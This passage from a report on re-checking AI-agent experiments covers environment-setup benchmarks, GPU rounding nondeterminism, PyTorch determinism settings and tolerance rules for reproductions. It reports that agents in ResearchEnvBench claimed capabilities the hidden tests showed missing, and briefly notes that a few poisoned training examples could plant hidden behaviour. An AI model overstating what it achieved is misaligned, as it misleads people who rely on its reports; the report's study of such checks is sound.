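The checker should record every repair, however small, and the reason for it. In *ReproBridge*, the change record separates repairs needed to make the code run, repairs needed to make it correct, and changes made for convenience. It also lists faults that the agents deliberately left unfixed. With such a record, a reader can undo a doubtful repair and the author can object to it. The record also saves the next checker time. In the ICSE study, the outside evaluators tried 12 of the team's recorded patches, and 11 worked.

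### How well AI agents build environments

Setting up someone else's code is tedious work that requires little scientific judgment, so it is an obvious job for an AI agent. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 44 machine learning repositories created since January 2024. Each agent started in a clean container with two GPUs and their driver but no machine learning software. It could install packages and add files but not edit the repository's own code. Hidden tests then checked what worked.

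The agents got the machine learning framework to detect the GPU in 80% to 93% of repositories. However, the repository's own program ran on one GPU in only 42% to 49% of the repositories where that was possible, and on several GPUs in 34% to 38%. Many of the failures came from components that must be compiled for a particular combination of framework and driver. For one repository, two agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes of software and then failed on the same missing component.

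In their reports on what they had achieved, three of the agents each claimed between 14 and 20 capabilities that the hidden tests showed were missing, often because the installation had finished without errors. The agent using GPT-5.1-Codex made only four such claims, mainly because it left a field blank when it was unsure. It was no better than the others at getting programs to run on several GPUs.

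Heye and colleagues gave their agent 311 packages that people had already tried to run. The agent produced a working environment for 23 of the 82 packages that had worked for people (28%). It also reported success on 46 that had not worked for people, though some of these successes may be false, as with the commented-out program. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had no graphical desktop or special hardware, so the 28% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

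Newer models do much better. Wang, Meng and colleagues gave four of them the original code of the 36 papers and asked them to reproduce 1,029 results. On average, the agents obtained between 68% and 89% of the results, counting only those where the program ran and the number matched. The papers were easier than the *ResearchEnvBench* repositories in one respect, since people had already reproduced every result.

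Repairing the environment once and passing it on still helps. In a smaller test on 12 papers, an agent reproduced 93.0% of the results with a complete repaired package and 88.5% without the environment setup instructions. Without those instructions, the agent had to rebuild a computer vision library from source for one paper because the prebuilt version did not fully support the GPU.

A checker who has an agent set up the environment should ask it for the log of a short run of the paper's own command, on the GPU that the full run will use. Such a log would have exposed most of the agents' false claims in *ResearchEnvBench* that an environment was ready.

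## Why the same training code gives different numbers on GPUs

Suppose a checker rebuilds the fine-tuning example in a clean container and repeats one training run with the agent's code, data and seed. The log shows 81.5% for that seed, but the re-run gets 81.2%. This can happen without either side making a mistake. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding, and these tiny differences grow during training until the resulting model is noticeably different.

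### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250.

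Every addition rounds its result, so the grouping of the additions can change the total. In the three-digit format, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each addition produces 1234, which rounds to 1230. But 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240, because the exact total, 1238, rounds to 1240.

GPUs usually add in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits, so each rounding error is small. But training adds up thousands of numbers of very different sizes, and each addition can lose a little. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers.

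### How a changed order becomes a different model

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and its loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient contains one number per weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. The training algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each number in the gradient is a sum of contributions from many pieces of text.

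Suppose three GPU cores each compute one contribution to such a number, and the contributions are 1230, 4 and 4. In some kernels (programs that run on a GPU), each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes. This "atomic addition" guarantees that every contribution is counted, but not the order in which they are added. If the total is rounded to three significant digits after each addition, it comes to 1230 when the 1230 is added first and 1240 when it is added last.

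In language models, this variation arises mainly in the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to other tokens. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times with FlashAttention, a widely used attention program. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. The deviation was zero when the additions were done in a fixed order instead of atomically.

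Splitting a sum across GPUs has a similar effect. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, one GPU adding 1230, 4 and 4 in that order gets 1230. If a second GPU adds the two 4s first, the combined total is 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. The two-GPU run gives 1240 every time, so the difference isn't random, but it never matches the one-GPU run. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *CertiSum* that the communication libraries that combine these partial sums choose a procedure based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout.

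A slightly different gradient produces slightly different weights. The next step starts from those weights, so its predictions, loss and gradient all differ too, even if every later addition happens in the same order. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared short training runs with the same starting model and seed. Their losses matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step on.

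Rhyner and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs during a training run changed the loss, even with everything else kept the same. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The loss matched that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run for 40 steps, then diverged at step 41, right after the first change in GPU count. Within 200 steps, the difference reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on computer code. A control run that stopped and resumed on one GPU at the same points stayed identical to the uninterrupted run, so saving and loading the model did not cause the difference.

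The ordinary runs used MXFP4, a four-bit format that rounds very coarsely. Results usually vary less in more precise formats. Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16, a common 16-bit format. As developers move to four-bit training to save money, re-runs on different equipment will probably differ more from the original.

### What a fixed seed removes

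Rounding is only one reason two runs differ, and setting a seed does not control it. The table lists the sources of variation by layer, starting with those closest to the author's code.

| Source of difference | What changes | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and other random choices in the model | Training starts from, or passes through, different values | Yes, on the same hardware and software | A generator that gives the same numbers on every machine |
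| Data order and augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as cropping an image) | The model sees the examples in a different order or form | Yes, if every library has a seed and the number of GPUs stays the same | A data loader that fixes the batches for any number of GPUs |
| Kernels with atomic additions | The order of additions depends on which core finishes first | No | Kernels with a fixed order |
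| Automatic choice of algorithms | The software times several algorithms and keeps the fastest | No | Switching the timing off |
| GPU model, driver and library versions | Instructions and rounding differ | No | The same equipment and software, or operations built to agree everywhere |
| Number of GPUs and batch size | Sums split at different points | No | The same layout, or sums without rounding errors |

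*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. On a single NVIDIA GPU, the sequence can also depend on how the software divides the work. Runs with different random numbers diverge immediately, so repeating an experiment on another type of chip may have the same effect as changing the seed.

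Changing the number of GPUs can also change which examples are batched together. Donaghy and colleagues found that this happens with ordinary data loaders because each GPU reads its own part of the data with its own generator. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps the batches the same for any number of GPUs, as long as the mix of data stays fixed.

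The order of examples within a batch also affects the results, although it should make no mathematical difference. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers on a TPU, a Google chip that repeats its arithmetic exactly. They put all 50,000 training images in a single batch and changed only their order. The ten models still made different predictions, because the chip had added the same contributions in a different order.

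Some differences between machines come from the chips themselves. To compute a × b + c, a chip can round once at the end or after each operation. According to Donaghy and colleagues, Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. Rhyner and colleagues measured the combined effect by training the same model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with each company's usual software. The losses differed starting at the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest was 20.10%.

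### Parallel arithmetic that repeats exactly

The random order in which parallel processors work explains only some of these differences, because it affects atomic additions and most kernels don't use them. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. The software assigns each sum to a single core, so the order within a sum stays the same whichever core finishes first. Attention's backward pass is the one common step in language-model training where avoiding atomic additions slows the computation significantly.

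Running a trained model can be fully repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical outputs from repeated runs that shared the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the number of GPUs that split each matrix multiplication. But *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model on an NVIDIA GH200 chip that matched its earlier output at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one attention program in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. Switching that program off made repeated runs bitwise identical, even on different machines of the same type, and did not slow the model.

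Variation in batch size is a main cause of changing answers from models on a shared server. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picked the most likely next token, and still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

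A server processes more requests together when it is busy. When a batch is small, there are too few separate sums to occupy every core, so the software splits individual sums among cores, which changes the rounding. Only the number of requests seems to matter, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found no case in which the text of the other requests affected an answer. When Thinking Machines used kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, a test with 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without them.

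This affects the test script in the fine-tuning example as well as the training. Rhyner and colleagues put 32 general-knowledge questions to Qwen3-8B in BF16 with deterministic settings, first one at a time and then in batches of four. Three answers changed, and seven changed when four GPUs shared the work. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also identifies the number of GPUs sharing a matrix multiplication as a critical source of differences that earlier fixes left in place.

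The effect on a score can be larger than the advantage a paper claims. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a measurement on one seven-billion-parameter model, in which batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In the fine-tuning example, the new method is ahead by 1.2 points. Some answers in that measurement differed in length by thousands of tokens, and long answers give a small numerical difference many chances to change a word. Accuracy on a test with one-word answers would probably change much less. A checker should test both models with the batch size and number of GPUs that the agent used, and the agent's log should include them.

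### PyTorch's settings and what they cost

Most machine learning code runs on a framework such as PyTorch, which has settings for repeatable runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page last updated in October 2025, describes the main ones:

- `torch.manual_seed(0)` sets the seed for PyTorch's own random numbers. Python, NumPy and the processes that load the data need seeds of their own.
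- `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` stops cuDNN from timing several algorithms and choosing the fastest. Timings vary, so without this setting the choice can change even on the same machine.
- `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms where it has them and stop with an error where it knows that it has none.

PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* adds that a handful of GPU operations remain nondeterministic unless the user also sets an environment variable, `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`, before the run.

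PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms. Results on a CPU and a GPU can differ even with the same seeds. The settings therefore help someone repeat a run on the same hardware and software. A container can only partly provide that match. The GH200 case also shows that an operation's results can vary without causing an error.

The word "deterministic" in a log or settings file is weak evidence that a rerun would give the same results. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, the guide to one of its training toolkits, describes a mode that continues instead of raising an error, so that existing training runs still work. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixed seeds as a low-overhead way to get the same course of training on the same hardware and software, and bitwise determinism as a separate goal. Fixed seeds keep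 the course of training the same only loosely, since losses from runs with the same seed can diverge at the third step.

A checker also can't make the agent's run deterministic after the fact. If the agent trained in the ordinary mode, the checker's deterministic runs will match each other but won't reproduce the agent's 81.5%. The settings are still useful for testing the checker's own setup. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* recommends checking that a result repeats on one device before comparing it with anything else. In the fine-tuning example, the checker could train twice for 50 steps in deterministic mode, which takes minutes. If the two runs disagree, the cause might be a missing seed or a kernel that the setting does not cover.

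The slowdown from deterministic settings depends heavily on the model and the GPU. Zhuang and colleagues timed ten image networks with these settings in TensorFlow, another framework. On a V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, GPU time ranged from 1.01 times normal for MobileNet to 1.85 times normal for VGG-19. A small network with large convolution filters took 7.46 times as long on the older P100, but 2.41 times as long on the V100 and 1.96 times as long on the T4. Their abstract reports the largest figure as an overhead of 746%, although 7.46 times as long is an overhead of 646%. Much of the slowdown came from having fewer algorithms to choose from.

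Newer measurements of the slowdown on language models are lower, but they often cover only part of the work. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3 processed up to 37.9% less data per second than the ordinary one. They reordered the work so that cores spend less time waiting for their turn to add, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up a whole language model block by 2% to 10%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for training and running models that add little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues quote a 2% overhead for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models.

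Replacing only the operation that causes the problem can slow training much less than a global setting does. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) did this for one pooling step in a medical network and reports about 1% extra training time, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's global setting. The six runs in the fine-tuning example cost $48, so a 2% slowdown would add about a dollar, and a 50% slowdown, the highest that Xia and colleagues measured with their record keeping included, would add $24. Agents could easily afford this for small experiments, and it would make later checks much simpler.

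### How much identical runs differ

Zhuang and colleagues separated the effects of seeds and GPU arithmetic. They trained each image classifier from scratch ten times (five times for ImageNet, a large image collection) under each of three conditions: both the seeds and the arithmetic could vary, the seeds varied but the arithmetic was deterministic, or the seeds were fixed and the arithmetic was left in its ordinary mode, as when a checker re-runs a paper's code. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy on a V100, in percentage points.

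| Network and dataset | Both vary | Only seeds vary | Only GPU arithmetic varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Fixing the seed greatly reduced the spread for the small network but did not reduce it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so small differences between columns mean little. The effects of the two kinds of noise are not additive, because once either one makes two runs diverge, training leads them to different models and the other adds little further difference. Network design affected the spread more than the dataset did. Adding batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, to the small network cut its spread from 0.86 to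 0.30 points.

Overall accuracy hides much of the difference between two runs. On ImageNet, pairs of ResNet-50 models trained from the same seed disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, almost as many as pairs trained from different seeds (14.89%). Accuracy also varies more for small groups than for the whole test set. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of accuracy for a single class was up to 23 times that of overall accuracy. Someone re-running an experiment should therefore expect to match the overall accuracy much more closely than the accuracy for each category.

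These figures come from image networks of a few years ago, each trained on one GPU. Zhuang and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Pham and others (2020) compared deep learning libraries on a single type of hardware and found the largest variance on LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s.

Fine-tuning a language model differs from this setup because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. In the runs that separated at the third step, the seed controlled only the order of the data, so fixing it removed less randomness. Recent measurements on language models are also harder to turn into an expected spread. Rhyner and colleagues stopped after 200 steps and compared losses, and a 4% difference in loss at one step is a poor guide to the difference in final test scores. It is safer to measure the spread directly by repeating one training run of the fine-tuning example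 three more times with the same seed. This would take 12 GPU-hours and cost $24, and the scores would help the checker set a tolerance.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to small numerical differences than ordinary fine-tuning. Usually one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) warn that even tiny discrepancies can destabilize training or stop it from improving.

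Thinking Machines trained a model with about eight billion parameters on mathematics problems in three ways. When it ignored the numerical mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when it added a standard correction, and also when it made the two programs' results identical in every bit. The company describes one run each way, so the comparison can't show how often the reward would collapse. It suggests that a checker who generates answers with different software or batch sizes could see a run fail that worked for its author.

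A reinforcement learning run can be repeated exactly, but setting a seed is not enough. *Reproducibility*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, tells users to remove FlashAttention-3, turn on deterministic modes in both the generating and the training software, and use a fixed procedure for combining sums across GPUs.

### Exact agreement on different machines

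The settings described so far make a run give the same results each time on the same equipment. Different machines give the same results only if they all do the arithmetic in the same order and round it the same way, or if they compute sums without rounding errors.

Gensyn, where Donaghy and colleagues work, took the first approach with a library called RepOps. According to *Verde*, RepOps can compute the entries of a matrix product in any order, because they don't affect one another, but it adds up the terms within each entry in a fixed order. For large matrices, this took 30% to 60% longer than ordinary multiplication. RepOps also rounds a × b + c twice in all cases, treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

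Training a whole model this way is much slower than the figures for matrix multiplication suggest. Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100 GPUs in 29.5 days. Ordinary PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as fast on eight. Gensyn used eight-bit integers for much of the arithmetic. In BF16, ordinary PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on eight GPUs. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained on about a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable model, and Open-1B scores lower on standard tests. If the ratios of 5.2 and 6.8 held for the fine-tuning example, its 24 GPU-hours would become 125 to 163, or $250 to $326.

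Anyone can repeat a single step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and check that every bit matches the published record. This exact check can catch changes that a check with a tolerance could miss. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few training examples can plant a hidden behavior in a model, and a change that small could pass as GPU noise.

CertiSum, a method by Rhyner and colleagues, computes exact sums and rounds them once at the end, so the result does not depend on the order of addition or the chip. Exact sums are usually slow, but numbers in MXFP4 have so few digits that FP32 can often add their products without rounding error. On web text, this was true for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. CertiSum uses a quick calculation to find the results that are certain to be exact and recomputes the others with slower methods.

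With CertiSum, Qwen3-8B had the same loss, weights and internal training state on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs through 200 steps, and changing the number of GPUs made no difference. The method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step for large batches and up to 77.3% for small ones. It was 16% to 22% slower on computer code than on web text because more of the results needed recomputing. The overhead is much smaller than Open-1B's, but the comparison isn't direct because CertiSum covers only one number format and the tests were short. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, when running trained models, the linear layers, which are plain matrix multiplications, gave bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

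Another option is to record the rounding. The author trains in a more precise format than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way borderline values were rounded. A checker with a different GPU follows this record wherever their own result is close to a rounding boundary. The author has to store the record, and the extra precision adds computation to both runs.

All of these methods work only if the author used them during the original run. Few authors have a reason to do so for an ordinary research paper, where agreement within a tolerance is usually enough. The methods make more sense for a developer that wants outsiders to audit how it trained a model, or that re-runs its own agents' experiments often enough to need a simple yes or no on whether the results match.

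### Models that the checker cannot control

If an experiment sends its answers to a commercial model for grading, the checker can't control any of the layers in the table. The provider chooses the hardware and software, and the batch size changes with the number of other customers. The provider can also update or retire the model. Donaghy and colleagues mention in passing that companies can move paying customers to a weaker model, citing a help page in which Anthropic explains why a conversation had switched models. An experiment that records only the model's public name may therefore have used more than one model.

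If the author saved the requests and responses, the checker can untangle some of this by sending the same requests several times. If the new responses differ from each other about as often as they differ from the saved ones, ordinary variation is enough to explain the difference. If the new responses agree with each other but not with the saved ones, the provider has probably changed the model or its settings. The checker can then recompute the score from the saved responses, and should report that as a last-mile check. If nobody saved the responses and the old version is gone, that part of the re-run is blocked.

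Authors can avoid the problem by grading with an open-weight model. If they fix the batch size and publish it along with the exact weights used, a checker with the same type of GPU should get the same grades.

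## Deciding how close is close enough

Suppose the checker retrains all six models in the fine-tuning example with fresh seeds. The new method averages 80.7% instead of the reported 81.4%, and the baseline averages 80.1% instead of 80.2%. The new method still leads, but by 0.6 points instead of 1.2. The table shows the result of applying common rules to this re-run, assuming that training runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

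| Rule | Verdict on the re-run | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise match | Fails | Deterministic runs on the same equipment |
| Agreement to the printed digits | Fails | Calculations without randomness, such as regressions and recounts |
| Within 5% of the reported score | Passes | Only when nobody knows how much the result varies |
| Inside a 95% interval from repeated runs | Passes (0.7 is less than 0.80) | Training and other noisy experiments |
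| Equivalence test with a margin of 1 point | Agreement not shown | When someone needs positive evidence of agreement and can pay for more runs |
| Same method ahead | Passes | Claims that one method beats another, together with a check on the size of the gain |
| Similar gain | Passes (0.6 lies between 0.1 and 2.3) | Claims about how much better a method is |

### Bits and printed digits

Requiring a bitwise match removes the need for judgment, so it is the best rule wherever a faithful re-run can achieve one. In ordinary GPU training, honestly reported results fail this test because parallel arithmetic changes the rounding between runs. The test also doesn't distinguish a difference of 0.001 points from a difference of 20.

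Calculations without randomness should agree to the printed digits. A printed score of 81.4% can be any value from 81.35% to 81.45%, so an unrounded recount of the saved answers may differ from it by up to 0.05 points, half a unit of the last digit. A negligible numerical difference can still push a value across a rounding boundary, so one program prints 81.3 and another 81.4. The checker should therefore compare unrounded values if the author's files contain them.

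Re-run regressions can often match the reported results almost exactly. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, AI agents reproduced the main estimates of ten papers from a management journal by translating the original code, mostly Stata, into Python or R. The study allowed differences of up to 15%, but nearly all the numbers agreed within rounding, and the few measurable gaps in the estimates and standard errors were at most 0.04%. The researchers had picked papers whose files allowed a reproduction, so other papers might do worse. But the 15% allowance would also have accepted an estimate from a noticeably different sample. A checker should report the measured difference along with the verdict, so that readers can tell a near-exact match from one that barely passed.

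Gao and Xiao (2026) used a stricter first test in a larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, in which agents reproduced the main estimates of 324 finance papers. If an estimate missed the published one by more than 10% and by more than half a unit of the last printed digit, a second agent searched the data and code for errors. The second condition prevents false alarms for small coefficients. If the published estimate is 0.02 and the re-run gives 0.0245, the gap is more than 20%, but the new estimate still rounds to 0.02.

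This test triggered a review for 271 of the 324 papers. Agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers from newer versions of commercial and public databases, which probably explains many of the gaps. A 10% limit works well as a trigger for closer inspection, but as a final verdict it would have failed most of these papers.

### Fixed percentages

A fixed percentage is easy to state and requires no repeated runs. The SCORE program, for example, accepted differences of up to 15% in social science results. For machine learning papers, Salunkhe and colleagues used the tolerance stated in the paper, or 5% of the reported value if there was none.

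A percentage tolerance ignores how much the result varies. One paper in their benchmark reported an average precision of 98.89% for a model that predicts links in a network. An agent trained the model with five seeds and got between 98.88% and 98.92%. The 5% rule accepts anything from 93.9% to 103.8%, a range that is about 100 times as wide as an interval based on the five runs and extends past the maximum possible score. At the other extreme, one paper used for developing the benchmark reported its main measure as 138.0 ± 88.1. Five percent of 138 is only 6.9, so if the paper had left out the spread, nearly every honest re-run would have failed.

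The tolerance under a percentage rule also depends on how the author expresses the number. A 5% tolerance is 4.1 points for an accuracy of 81.4%, but 0.9 points for the same result written as an error rate of 18.6%.

A tolerance can even be wider than the improvement a paper claims. Another paper in the benchmark introduced a training technique for language models and reported a perplexity of 25.76 with the technique and 26.73 without it. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The agent's re-run gave 24.93 with the technique and 25.07 without it. Because 24.93 is within 5% of 25.76, the run counted as a reproduction, although the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. The paper's own baseline of 26.73 would also have passed, since it is only 3.8% above 25.76. The grader noted the smaller improvement but did not change the verdict.

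Salunkhe and colleagues foresaw this problem. They did not allow the 5% tolerance for any claim that one method beats another, because a method could lose to its baseline and still score within 5% of it. But they had recorded the perplexity result as a single number to match, so that rule did not apply. A checker should therefore decide what kind of claim a number supports before choosing a rule for it. In the fine-tuning example, a 5% tolerance around 81.4% would accept the baseline's 80.2% as a successful re-run of the new method.

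### Intervals from repeated runs

If the author and the checker both report averages over several runs, the natural tolerance is the range that honest re-runs would cover 95% of the time. Let σ be the standard deviation between single runs, n the number of runs behind the reported average and m the number of new runs. Assuming that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the tolerance is

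1.96 × σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

The formula has two fractions because both averages are uncertain. In the example, σ is 0.5 and the report averages three runs. One new run may differ from 81.4% by up to 1.96 × 0.5 × √(1/3 + 1) = 1.13 points, so any score from 80.3% to 82.5% is consistent with the report. A new average of three runs may differ by up to 1.96 × 0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.80 points.

A common mistake is to use the confidence interval of the reported average, 81.4 ± 0.57, as the tolerance. That interval describes where the method's true average probably lies, but it leaves out the variation in the new runs. A checker who used it would reject about a third of honest results when comparing a single new run, and about a sixth when comparing a new three-run average.

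These figures assume that σ is known. Usually the only evidence is the spread of the reported runs, and three runs give a very poor estimate. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1. The formula allows for this by replacing σ with the estimate s, and 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution, which depends on how many runs went into the estimate:

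t × s × √(1/n + 1/m).

When the standard deviation is estimated from three runs, t is 4.30, which widens the tolerance for one new run from 1.13 to about 2.5 points. The acceptable range is then 78.9% to 83.9%, which includes the baseline. With the same estimated standard deviation of 0.5 points, the tolerance would be about 1.5 points for five reported runs and about 1.2 for ten.

The checker can also combine the spread of several similar experiments. If both methods vary by about the same amount, combining their six runs lowers t to 2.78 and the tolerance for one new run to 1.6 points. With 20 such comparisons in a report, t falls to 1.99, almost as good as knowing σ. This works only if the experiments vary by similar amounts, so a checker should not combine large models with small ones, or long test sets with short ones.

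Siegel and colleagues used intervals of this kind to test whether AI agents can re-run published code. They ran each package three times by hand and accepted an agent's answer if it fell inside the 95% prediction interval of those runs. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. For the others, the interval shrinks to a single value, so the agent's answer must match it exactly. The intervals are centered on the manual runs instead of the published numbers, so an agent can pass even if the paper is wrong.

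The prediction interval method fails when results vary widely between runs. Siegel and colleagues excluded packages with this problem from their test. One of them printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. A prediction interval from those two runs would extend from about −3.4 to 4.6, so any probability would pass. A checker who can't exclude such an experiment should report that it is too noisy to confirm the number.

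σ also depends on which seeds the checker uses. The 0.5 in the example is for runs with different seeds. If the checker reuses the agent's seeds, only the differences in GPU arithmetic remain, and for many models these are smaller. If σ is 0.2 points for runs with the same seed, the tolerance for a re-run of one seed is 1.96 × 0.2 × √2 = 0.55 points, so a logged score of 81.5% and a re-run score of 81.2% agree. For the average of three re-run seeds, the tolerance falls to 0.32 points, compared with 0.80 for fresh seeds.

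So reusing the seeds lets a checker detect smaller errors for the same $48 of GPU time. But it can't reveal that the agent tried many seeds and kept the ones that happened to score well, because those seeds will score well again. A checker who suspects this should use fresh seeds and accept the wider tolerance.

### How many seeds are enough

The table gives the 95% tolerance when the report and the re-run use the same number of seeds and σ is 0.5 points. The cost covers the checker's runs of both methods at $8 per run.

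| Seeds per method, in the report and in the re-run | Tolerance for one method's score | Tolerance for the gain | Cost of the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.96 | $16 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.13 | $48 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | $80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.62 | $160 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | $320 |

Halving the tolerance takes four times as many seeds in both the original experiment and the re-run. The checker can't make up for too few seeds in the original. If the reported average came from three seeds and the checker used thousands, the tolerance for one score would still be 0.57 points, because the reported average is that uncertain. The number of seeds is therefore mostly the author's responsibility, and the author has to choose it before anyone thinks about a re-run.

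MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. Mattson (2020) explains in slides on the benchmark that this time varies because training does not always take the same number of steps to reach the target. According to MLCommons, companies run each benchmark a number of times set by its rules, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest.

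Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* lists the minimum number of runs for several kinds of model: 40 for medical image segmentation, 10 for speech recognition, 5 for image classification and 3 for a large language model. According to Dell, the number depends on how much the result varies, what a run costs and how likely training is to reach the target. The three runs for a large language model are probably a concession to cost, and discarding the fastest and slowest leaves only one. AMD's instructions for reproducing its results in a later round, version 5.1, use ten runs for fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters.

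MLPerf also uses a program to compare each submitted model's speed of convergence with that of reference runs, called reference convergence points. The same comparison is useful for ordinary re-runs. If the checker's model reaches 81.4% in half as many steps as were logged for the original run, the two runs probably trained differently, even though their final scores match.

### Agreement on the conclusion

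Readers of the fine-tuning report mainly want to know whether the new method beats the baseline, and by how much. The re-run should therefore compare the gains as well as the scores. Each gain is the difference between two averages, so its uncertainty is larger, and the tolerance becomes

1.96 × σ × √(2/n + 2/m).

With three seeds per method on both sides, the margin is 1.13 points, so a fresh comparison could return a gain anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.3 when the agent reported 1.2. The re-run gain of 0.6 is well inside that range, but the range also includes a gain of 0.1, which would give nobody a reason to switch methods. To confirm the gain to within half its size, or 0.6 points, the agent and the checker would each need 11 seeds per method, at a cost of $176 each.

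The weakest check on the conclusion is whether the same method comes out ahead. If the agent's report is honest, the order reverses in about 2% of re-runs with three seeds per method and about 7% of re-runs with one seed per method. But if the two methods are equally good, the new one still comes out ahead in half of all re-runs.

Salunkhe and colleagues used this check for 21 of their 100 papers and accepted any lead, so a score of 41% against a baseline of 40% would count as a success. They reasoned that the claim was only that the method wins, which is fair when the paper claims nothing more. But a single comparison of this kind is very weak evidence, so a checker who has to rely on direction should repeat it with several seeds. For 14 other papers, the result had to clear a threshold stated in the paper. In one case it had to match the size of a reported improvement, and in another it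 had to fall within a reported range.

Gao and Xiao counted an estimate as reproduced if it had the published sign, was statistically significant with a p-value of at most 0.10, and differed from the published estimate by at most 25%. In some statistical models, a difference of less than a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation was also close enough. Of 305 claims, 128 (42%) met all three conditions. Another 49 failed only on significance, so dropping that condition would have raised the rate to 58%. Dropping only the closeness condition would have raised it to 53%, because 35 claims failed on closeness alone.

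The same re-runs can therefore produce quite different headline rates depending on the rule for what counts as close enough, so a rate means little unless the author also reports that rule. The rates in this study are also low because the agents had the authors' own files for only a few papers, so most attempts were closer to reimplementations than to re-runs.

### Equivalence tests

A result inside the 95% interval shows only that the re-run gives no strong reason to doubt the reported number. A noisy experiment passes easily because its interval is wide. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The checker chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter to readers, and has to show that the true difference is probably smaller. At the usual 5% error level, the test succeeds if

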